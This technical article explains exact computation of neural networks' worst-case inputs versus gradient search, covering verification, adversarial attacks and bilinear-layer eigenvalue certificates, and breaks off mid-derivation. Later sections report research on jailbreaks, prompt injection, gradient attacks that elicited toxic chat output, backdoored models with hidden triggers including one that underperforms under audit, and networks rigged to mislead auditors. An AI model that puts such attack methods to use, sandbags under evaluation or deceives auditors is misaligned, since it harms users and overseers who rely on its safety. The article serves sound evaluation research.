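# Computing worst-case inputs exactly instead of searching for them by gradient descent

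## The worst-case input problem and what counts as an exact answer

The worst-case input of a neural network is the permitted input that maximizes a chosen output. That output may be the activity of a single neuron in an image classifier, or the score that a controller gives to an action it should never take. Interpretability researchers look for such inputs because an input that strongly activates a neuron is a clue to what the neuron responds to. Safety engineers look for them to find out, before anyone relies on a network, how badly it can behave.

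Programs usually look for a worst-case input by starting from some input, repeatedly changing it a little in whatever direction raises the output, and keeping the input with the highest output. Some automated red-teaming (the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave) works this way. The search produces a useful, concrete example but doesn't prove that no worse one exists. For networks with a simple enough mathematical form, a program can instead compute the true maximum output and prove that no input exceeds it.

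### What the network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might hold the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output list a score for each label the photograph could get. In between sit the layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_{i−1} is the list coming in, W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a list of constants, and σ is a simple function called the activation function. Each entry of z_i belongs to one neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. Most work on verification assumes that σ is the ReLU, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A network of weights and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear: its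 input space divides into regions, and within each region the output follows a single linear formula.

A bilinear layer has no activation function. It applies two weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that the layer's output in any chosen direction equals xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric "interaction matrix" whose entries give the strength of the interaction between each pair of inputs. For example, a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ has a Q with ½ in the two off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. Because these outputs are quadratic, their maxima are tractable in a different way from those of ReLU networks.

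The gradient of an output gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes as that number increases slightly. Together, these rates give the direction of steepest local increase. Gradient ascent takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and steps again. A search for worst-case inputs uses these steps to adjust the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, also moves the input back into the permitted set after any step that leaves it. It is called descent because it minimises the negative of the quantity the attacker wants to raise.

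### One problem behind three tasks

The worst-case input problem is to

maximise f(x) over all x in X,

where f(x) is the one number of interest and X is the set of permitted inputs. Usually X has to be bounded, or there may be no maximum at all, since a piecewise-linear or quadratic function can grow for ever as its input grows.

Feature visualisation means optimising an input so that it strongly activates a chosen part of a network. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) defines this as maximising f(x) over x in X, where f is the activation of one neuron and X is either a finite dataset or a continuous space of possible inputs. A program can find the exact maximum over a finite dataset by running the network on every item, though the answer is exact only for that dataset. It can't enumerate a continuous space, so the usual method, described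 in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), is to start from a random image and follow the gradient.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier fails. In this case, f is the classifier's loss, which grows as its answer gets worse, and X is the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of a given image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the known attacks, including PGD, as different attempts to maximise f over X.

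Safety verification is a yes-or-no problem. A specification gives a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output, and the task is to decide whether the condition holds for every input in the set. A standard case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five measurements of the two aircraft, scores five possible actions, and recommends the one with the lowest score. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one required property, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Let X be the set of such situations, and let f(x) be the lowest score among the other four actions minus the score of "clear of conflict". The property holds if the maximum of f over X is below zero.

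A solver for yes-or-no questions can also find the maximum if we run it repeatedly with different values of c, asking each time "does f stay at or below c?" If the maximum lies between 1.0 and 2.2, seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, locate it to within 0.01.

### A worked example

A witness is a specific input in X that reaches a given value, which proves that the maximum is at least that value. A certificate is a proof that no input in X exceeds a given value. The gap is the difference between the values of the best witness and the best certificate. An exact answer consists of a witness and a certificate whose values agree within a stated numerical tolerance.

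Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(−x), with X = [−1, 1].

f falls from 1.0 at x = −1 to zero at x = 0, stays at zero until x = 0.6, and then climbs steeply to 1.2 at x = 1. The point x = 1 is the global maximum, where f is highest over all of X. The point x = −1 is only a local maximum, because f is higher there than at nearby points but lower than at x = 1.

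Gradient ascent from a uniformly drawn start has three possible outcomes. In 20% of cases, the start lies above 0.6, where the slope is 3, and the search moves right until it reaches the true maximum of 1.2. In 50%, the start is negative, where the slope is −1, and the search moves left to the edge of X and stops at a value of 1.0. In the remaining 30%, the start lies between 0 and 0.6, where the slope is zero, so the search stays where it started, on the lowest part of the function. A different step size would not change these shares, because every move leads away from the flat part.

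Restarts help a good deal here. The chance that ten independent starts all miss the right-hand slope is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and with twenty starts it is about 1%. But those figures depend on each start having a 20% chance of reaching the slope, and nobody running a search on a real network knows the corresponding chance. If we replace the first term with 1200·ReLU(x − 0.999), the maximum is still 1.2 at x = 1, but only one start in 2,000 reaches it, and a search with 1,000 restarts misses it about 61% of the time. Such a search would return 1.0 from hundreds of separate runs, which looks like strong agreement.

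Real networks can have spikes of this sort. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small classifiers to misclassify certain preselected inputs and to resist attack everywhere else nearby. They kept 206 planted inputs that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor a further set of attacks had found. In the two networks where they measured this distance, a planted input was on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified one, although the permitted changes were as large as 0.2 and 0.5. Because they created these spikes on purpose, the result doesn't show how common spikes are in ordinary networks.

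The certificate comes from a different calculation. An easy way to get an upper bound on f is to bound its two terms separately. On [−1, 1] the first term is at most 1.2 and the second at most 1.0, so f is at most 2.2. This is a relaxation, an easier problem that allows outputs the network can't produce. The first term peaks only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so no input reaches both peaks, and the bound of 2.2 is valid but loose. The gap between the bound and the value of f is 1.0 for the witness x = 1 and 1.2 for the poorer witness x = −1. The gap alone doesn't show whether the witness is too low or the bound too high.

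Splitting X at zero settles it.

| Part of X | Bound on 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) | Bound on ReLU(−x) | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| [0, 1] | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The network's output is at most 1.0 in the left half, which is below the witness value of 1.2, so that half can be ruled out. In the right half the output is at most 1.2, and x = 1 attains it, so the gap is zero and the proof is complete. If the search had found only x = −1, the right half would have remained open with a bound of 1.2, and running the network at x = 1, where that bound is tight, would have supplied the missing witness. The version with the narrow spike has exactly the same table. The spike's width determines how hard it is to find the maximum by gradient ascent, but here it doesn't affect the proof.

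This procedure is called branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and discards every case whose upper bound is too low to matter. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes verification as a branch-and-bound procedure that stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a small ε. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers split either the input set or the state of a ReLU, fixing it as on or off. In the example, the two kinds of split are the same because ReLU(−x) switches off at x = 0.

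This example is easier than most because f is convex. Its maximum must therefore lie at one end of the interval, so evaluating f at −1 and 1 would have been enough to prove the answer. Networks generally subtract some neurons from others, which makes them nonconvex. Even when a network is convex, a box with d input coordinates has 2ᵈ corners to check.

### Checking an answer

Anyone can check the witness in the example by running the network on x = 1 and confirming that the output is 1.2, regardless of how the search found it. The certificate is a claim about every number between −1 and 1, so no number of individual runs can establish it. It needs an argument that covers the whole interval, and checking the certificate means following that argument through every case.

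The example had two cases. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the size of such a proof depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, each with a ReLU that can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers for ReLU networks succeed only because good bounds rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

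A verifier, meaning a program that issues certificates, is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Bounding the two terms separately, without splitting, is sound but incomplete. It gives an upper bound of 2.2, so it can't confirm that f stays below 2, even though this is true. With splitting, the same method can confirm it. Gradient ascent can prove that f exceeds 1.1 somewhere by producing x = 1, but it can never prove that f stays below 2.

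A program that declares a property proved because a search found no violation is therefore unsound, however rarely it errs. SobolBox, an entrant in the field's annual competition, works this way, and its developer calls its claims that no violation exists "high-confidence but unsound". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 204 such claims from SobolBox and only two incorrect results of any kind. That count may leave out some errors, because the right answer is generally unknown beforehand and a false claim of safety normally comes to light only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

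A verifier can also give wrong answers because of a bug, even if its method is proven sound. When Zhou and colleagues tested leading verifiers on their planted inputs, versions of three of them wrongly reported some of the networks as safe. They traced the errors of two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, to a software library that both use. The library's code was written for average-pooling layers whose windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

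One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, more trustworthy program can check it. The obstacle is the size of these proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that shrinks them by an order of magnitude. Safety claims are still harder to check than claimed violations. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition requires a witness for every claimed violation and runs the network on it, while requiring a written proof for every safety claim remains a longer-term goal.

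### Exact for the problem as stated

An exact answer holds for the f and X specified, and a small change to either can change the answer. Widening X in the example by 0.01 at each end raises the maximum from 1.2 to 1.23. A proof that f never exceeds 1.2 on the original interval and a "counterexample" at x = 1.01 would then both look correct. Earlier rounds of the competition allowed such conflicts because the judges accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. An output may miss its condition by up to 0.0001 without penalty, but a counterexample that needs this allowance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

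The certified function can also differ slightly from the f that the computer runs, because most verifiers model the network with real numbers, while computers round. The result of rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in which researchers found inputs that break a certified property when the network runs in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The larger difficulty is that X may not contain the inputs people care about. Realistic photographs and sentences have no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually use small regions around known examples instead. These regions leave out most of the inputs a network will receive, and they can also include inputs it never will. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0, for which verifiers commonly allow any value in between. A verifier can then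 return a worst-case input of 0.97, which has no real meaning. Similarly, the safeNLP benchmark, which concerns chatbots, takes the numerical codes for several rewordings of a sentence and allows every point in the smallest box around them, whether or not any sentence has that code. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues note that an expert in the field may not consider a violation reported by a verifier to be one.

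Some problems avoid most of these difficulties. For a controller whose state consists of a few physical quantities, X can be the entire range of states, as it is in one of the competition's benchmarks, which uses systems of two to six dimensions. By contrast, the set of inputs that could provoke dangerous behaviour in a language model and the number that would measure that behaviour are both hard to write down at all.

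## What gradient search finds and what it leaves open

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation began as a constrained maximisation problem. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what a unit deep inside a network responds to, and looked for

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ fixes the overall size of the input, which keeps the problem bounded. For a unit in the first layer the problem has an exact answer. The unit's total input is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, which is largest at x = ρw/‖w‖, so the worst-case input is simply a picture of the weights. Deeper units have no such formula. For those, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, took a step along the gradient, rescaled the image to the fixed size, and repeated this until the activation stopped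 rising much.

They did this from nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a deep unit is a highly nonconvex function of the input. They concluded that either they were consistently lucky or these functions tend to have a single peak. The worked example suggests a third possibility, that all nine starts missed a narrow, higher peak.

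The method works less well on larger networks. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied it to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on photographs, and got images full of noise that the network still responded to strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples. To get legible pictures, researchers add a regulariser, which is a penalty or constraint that favours natural-looking images, or describe the image in different coordinates. Most of these techniques change the optimisation problem, so its solution may no longer be the input that produces the strongest response.

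| Technique | What the search maximises | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | f(x) | The image is mostly noise |
| Frequency penalty | f(x) − λR(x), where R measures roughness | It suppresses real edges as well as noise |
| Transformation robustness | The average of f over slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of x | It rejects inputs that work only in one exact position |
| Learned prior | f(G(z)), where G is a model that generates realistic images | The content may come from G instead of the network |
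| Fourier coordinates | f(x), by a different route | It changes which local maximum the search reaches |

The picture in the second row, x̂, maximises f − λR, so its activation can be well below the true maximum of f, which is reached at x*. Since x̂ scores at least as well as x* on the penalised objective, f(x*) − f(x̂) is at most λ(R(x*) − R(x̂)). This bound is large when x* is much rougher than x̂, and the noisy images from unregularised searches suggest that x* often is. If x̂ lies in X, it still shows that the maximum is at least f(x̂).

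Fourier coordinates describe an image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. The change is reversible, so the same images are available and the same ones are maxima, but the direction of steepest ascent is different. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use these coordinates for vision transformers and older image networks, with 1,000 steps per picture. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps and noticed that the activation kept improving as they added exponentially more. They couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different maxima. The resulting picture is where the search stopped, which may not even be a local maximum.

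A single picture can also show only one of several things that activate a unit. In one example from Olah and colleagues, a picture suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images at once to activate the unit while differing from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

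### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will. They started with a unit in the image classifier Inception-V1 that responds to feathers, and added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation. The two are easy to tell apart because the synthetic images start as noise and never come to resemble photographs. The rewired unit passes on the feather response when the input is a photograph, and the response of a unit that detects doughnuts when the input is synthetic. Its visualisation therefore shows a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues shuffled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way,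 the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Manipulating a second network, ResNet-50, didn't require a detector. Visualisations drive units to much higher activations than photographs do, so the manipulation added components that stay at zero on photographs and dominate at higher activations. Visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change. A better search would probably not expose this manipulation. The added components produce the highest activations, so an exact maximiser over all possible images should return much the same picture.

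Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1 that had not been rigged. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. They became more similar only in the last third.

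They also proved a theorem that applies to exact maxima. Suppose we know the highest and lowest values of f and an input that attains each. If we guess the halfway value for every other input, we are never wrong by more than half the range. No rule based on this knowledge can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or for piecewise-linear functions in particular. The worked example above illustrates why. The broad-slope and narrow-spike versions both have a maximum of 1.2 at x = 1 and a minimum of zero, but at x = 0.9 the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs zero.

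Defenders of feature visualisation usually say that its pictures are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means, as Olah and colleagues did with the dog fur. Geirhos and colleagues largely accept this, and recommend the method for exploration rather than confirmation, always alongside real examples. The theorem sets a harsh standard because it concerns prediction at every input from the extremes alone, and researchers normally know more than that. The defence is weaker for an outside auditor, who has to consider that the developer may have altered the network. Exploration is also not always fruitful. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) found that simple activation maximisation gave too little visual insight into medical-imaging networks.

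For safety, the maximum value matters more than what the input that produces it looks like. An exact computation would give that value even where it explains nothing about ordinary behaviour.

### Projected gradient descent and restarts

Attacks on image classifiers keep the objective as it is and restrict the input instead. Each step of PGD is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))),

where L is the classifier's loss and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by α. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the projection Π simply cuts off any change larger than that.

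The most thorough early test of restarts is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The local maxima lay far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The paper therefore conjectures that no other gradient-based attack will find much higher losses, though it concedes that isolated higher maxima may exist.

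By the arithmetic in the worked example, if 3 in 100,000 possible starts led to a higher peak, there is about a 5% chance that all 100,000 starts in the experiment would miss it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starts lead to a higher peak, but it does not show how high a missed peak could be. The region around such a peak could still be wide, because in many dimensions a wide region can fill a tiny fraction of the permitted box. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a region half as wide as the box in each direction fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of it.

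Most evaluations use far fewer starts. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the success rate of PGD against every group of vision models tested but didn't change the ranking of the two designs the paper compares. A weak search may therefore still rank models correctly even when it underestimates how often attacks can succeed.

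### Masked gradients

All of this assumes that the gradient is useful. If we round the output in the worked example to the nearest 0.001, the maximum is still 1.2 and the upper bounds in the table still hold, but the function becomes a staircase. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent stays where it starts. Researchers say a network has masked gradients when bad inputs exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

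Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The papers proposing these defences claimed that they resisted attackers with full access to the network, but gave no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues used new attacks to break six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper had placed on the attacker.

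One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of on-off digits that record which thresholds its brightness exceeds. A tiny change in brightness usually flips none of them, so the gradient vanishes. The defence's designers anticipated this and built a special attack for such inputs. Their best network kept 80% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same network but computed the gradient as if each threshold were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% of a network with adversarial training (training on attacked images) but no encoding. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image, so any single gradient depends on chance. Its designers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over many random transformations reduced this to zero.

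Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds bad inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

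Each sign shows that the search is doing worse than it should. The absence of these signs proves little, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Later researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test for masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some masked gradients show none of the usual signs.

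### Searching over text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A program can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding but can't follow it, because a small step away from one token's embedding generally lands on a point that belongs to no token. What it can do is estimate the effect of swapping token a for token b:

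f(b) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a) · (e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. This approximation is good for small moves, and a swap is usually a large one. The gradient therefore provides only a rough ranking of candidate swaps, which the program has to check by running the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has about a million single-token swaps and about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. If an improvement requires changing several tokens together, and each change on its own makes things worse, a search that swaps one token at a time gets stuck.

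The objective is also harder to write down. Harmful replies can take countless forms, so attackers usually optimise a simpler stand-in. As with the regularisers, the search then maximises something other than the quantity of interest.

Automated methods for red-teaming language models fall into two broad groups. Those with access to the weights use gradients to choose edits to the prompt. The others have another language model write prompts, score the target's replies, and build on the prompts that come closest to succeeding.

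When these searches fail, the model may be robust or the search may be weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to distinguish the two. They had run two leading gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. Even when allowed 30 tokens, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. They then built test cases that were certain to have a solution. They put huge numbers of short token sequences in front of a fixed piece of text and recorded how the small model GPT-2 continued. Where there were too many sequences to try them all, they tried up to a million at random. Whenever a very rare continuation appeared, with a frequency of about one in a million, they knew that some sequence produced it. The attacks then had to find any sequence with the same effect.

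ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept images, including some built on Vicuna, by running PGD on the pixels, and produced toxic output every time. The comparison isn't perfect, because images give the attacker a much larger set of inputs and the experiment put no tight limit on the changes, but it shows that the training had not removed the behaviour. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too, and a stronger method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appeared the following month.

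### How far text search has come

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) measures how well GCG and its successors find inputs that are both effective and fluent. Fluency matters because readable text is more likely to turn up in actual use and reveals more about what the model responds to. Of the benchmark's 715 tasks, 205 involve activating a chosen internal feature of a language model as strongly as possible, and 500 involve rewriting one sentence of a story so that a different word becomes the likely continuation. The other ten involve recovering the hidden trigger that makes a backdoored model misbehave when it appears in the input.

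Unlike GCG, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) favours readable text. It maximises f(t) − λC(t), where C(t) measures how unpredictable the text t is. The λC(t) term plays the same role as the frequency penalty for images. Graham and colleagues introduce two variants that help EPO escape local maxima. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o occasionally rewrite the candidates, and EPO-Inpainting keeps the most effective tokens and has another language model fill in the rest. To compare methods fairly, they counted only outputs whose unpredictability fell in the range of human writing, a measure that agreed closely with human ratings of fluency.

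On the feature tasks, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO for 60.0% of features, than GCG for 92.4%, than prompts written by GPT-4o for 98.6%, and than the strongest example from a large training corpus for 96.9%. One feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, judging by its strongest corpus examples, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Gradient search can therefore find strongly activating inputs that a dataset lacks. However, these win rates only compare methods with each other. Nobody knows the true maximum for any of these features, so a method could win every comparison and still be far below it. GPT-4o did best on the story tasks, where it had the advantage of being told the desired word.

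Scores are much lower on the backdoored models, where the correct answer is known. When the trigger was a single-token password, EPO recovered it in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens, or the more diffuse trigger of a model that underperformed when its input suggested an audit. Graham and colleagues attribute the password failures to the lack of any reward until the complete phrase is present, which gives a token-by-token search no signal of partial progress. EPO elicited the audit behaviour nearly 100% of the time when they gave it a better target, a detector trained on examples of the trigger, but this is little help to someone who doesn't already have such examples.

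Recovering a trigger is a stricter test than finding a worst-case input. In some of the backdoored models, EPO found inputs that caused the bad behaviour without the trigger. This counts as success on the worst-case problem, because any input that causes the behaviour is enough.

Results on larger models also depend heavily on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, which adapt to the defence they face, bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes). The attacker's computing budget also matters. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training of a text-retrieval model seemed to help far more against an attack limited to 128 steps than against one that tracked more candidates for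 up to 512 steps.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar gap between adaptive and fixed attacks. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against a point release that followed. A method that makes a single attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against the point release, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive attack came from declining to engage, which doesn't necessarily make a model harder to break when it does engage. For the worst-case question, any rate above zero proves that the forbidden output is reachable, and the percentages measure how much effort it takes to reach it.

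### What a failed search is worth

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often it succeeds when there is something to find. Call this rate q, and let p be the probability, before the search, that a bad input exists. After a failure, the probability is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p is 50% and q is 11.1% (ARCA's score on the test cases with known solutions), a failure lowers the probability only to 47%. If q were 95%, a failure would lower it to about 5%.

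The difficulty is knowing q. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should at least pass tests like theirs before anyone treats its failure to find a bad input as evidence that none exists, but the bad inputs in a real model may be harder to find than planted ones. q can be very low for spikes like those Zhou and colleagues planted in small classifiers, and practically zero for a cryptographically hidden trigger. Researchers can measure q against exact answers on small image classifiers, but they have only planted examples for large language models.

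A failed search can support a narrower claim, that attackers with the same methods and computing power will probably fail too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* defends this kind of assurance by comparing it to cryptography, which also assumes that attackers have limited computing power. The comparison overstates the assurance, because cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented, breaks their systems, whereas a failed PGD attack is evidence only about PGD and similar methods. Six of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had withstood their designers' attacks and then failed completely against new attacks that still followed gradients but computed them differently.

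## Exact maxima of quadratic components

For a bilinear layer, unlike for most networks, a short calculation finds the exact maximum of an output and proves it. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Lee Sharkey proposed these layers as an interpretability tool because they are nonlinear but much easier to analyse than layers with ordinary activation functions.

### From two weight matrices to one

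Neuron a of a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, w_a·x and v_a·x, where w_a and v_a are rows of the weight matrices W and V. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of input numbers:

(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = Σᵢⱼ w_aᵢ v_aⱼ xᵢ xⱼ = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x.

An output direction is a weighted sum of neurons, with weights u_a. Neuron a computes the quadratic form xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x, so the sum is also a quadratic form, xᵀBx, with B = Σ_a u_a w_a v_aᵀ.

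B is generally not symmetric, but replacing it with the symmetric interaction matrix Q = (B + Bᵀ)/2 does not change the layer's output. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, only the sum B₁₂ + B₂₁ affects the output, and Q splits each such sum equally between the two entries. The difference between B and Q is A = (B − Bᵀ)/2, which changes sign when transposed. Because xᵀAx is a scalar, it equals its own transpose. Therefore xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx is zero.

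An eigenvector of a matrix Q is a direction q that Q only scales, so Qq = λq, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d real eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and corresponding perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, q_d of length one.

### The largest eigenvalue is the maximum

Let X be the set of all inputs of length one. Any such x is a combination of the eigenvectors, with coefficients cᵢ = qᵢ·x whose squares add up to 1, and

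xᵀQx = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_d c_d².

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one, λ₁. It equals λ₁ at x = q₁, where all the weight is on c₁, so the maximum is λ₁ and the witness is q₁. For inputs of length ρ, the maximum is ρ²λ₁.

The certificate is that λ₁I − Q is positive semidefinite, which means that yᵀ(λ₁I − Q)y ≥ 0 for every y. A computer can check this up to a small tolerance δ by factoring (λ₁ + δ)I − Q as LLᵀ. For every x of length one, λ₁ + δ − xᵀQx then equals the squared length of Lᵀx, which can't be negative, so a single factorisation shows that xᵀQx is at most λ₁ + δ for all such inputs.

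Take a single neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), which computes x₁(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² + x₁x₂. Its matrices are

B = [1 1; 0 0] and Q = [1 ½; ½ 0],

with the rows separated by semicolons. The eigenvalues of Q solve λ² − λ − ¼ = 0, so they are (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207 and (1 − √2)/2 ≈ −0.207. The top eigenvector is about (0.924, 0.383), which lies at 22.5° to the first axis. Since w lies at 0° and v at 45°, the worst-case input points exactly halfway between them. An input of length one along either w or v gives only 1.

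The example also shows why B has to be made symmetric first. The eigenvalues of B itself are 1 and 0, but the true maximum is greater than 1.

The same pattern holds for any single neuron. The maximum is (w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖)/2, reached halfway between the directions of w and v, and the minimum is (w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖)/2. One neuron has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A direction that combines many neurons can have many of each, so it has no such simple geometric description, but the calculation is the same.

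Many language models fix the length of each layer's input by applying RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A vector with d entries then has length √d (a learned rescaling usually follows, which we can fold into W and V). The output of a bilinear layer after this normalisation can't exceed dλ₁, whatever the rest of the model does. However, the witness is a vector inside the model, and there may be no text that produces it.

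### What the proof adds

Gradient ascent works very well on this problem. Each step of size α multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by 1 + 2αλᵢ and then rescales the vector to length one. If α is small, all these factors are positive and c₁ has the largest, so the other coefficients gradually shrink towards zero. The search fails only if c₁ starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start. There are no lower local maxima, because at any eigenvector qᵢ with a smaller eigenvalue, moving x slightly towards q₁ raises the output.

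So for a bilinear layer without biases, a long enough gradient search usually finds the same maximum as the exact method, but only the exact method proves that no input does better. Gradient ascent can also supply a candidate, which the factorisation can then certify as the maximum.

### Biases

Biases add a constant to each factor. A neuron then computes

(w·x + s)(v·x + t) = xᵀQx + (tw + sv)·x + st,

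which has a linear term as well as a quadratic one. Pearce and colleagues handle this by appending a 1 to the input, which folds everything into one larger interaction matrix. That is convenient for inspecting the weights, but it doesn't solve the maximisation. The top eigenvector of the larger matrix generally can't have both a 1 in the last place and the right length in the others.

Maximising f(x) = xᵀQx + b·x over inputs of length one is a version of the trust-region subproblem. The name comes from optimisation methods that repeatedly approximate a function by a quadratic and trust the approximation only within a certain distance. An input x of length one is a global maximum exactly when there is a number λ such that

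(λI − Q)x = b/2, and λI − Q is positive semidefinite.

The first condition says that the gradient, 2Qx + b, points straight out of the sphere, so no small move along the sphere raises f at first order. The second rules out false peaks. If both hold, then for any other y of length one,

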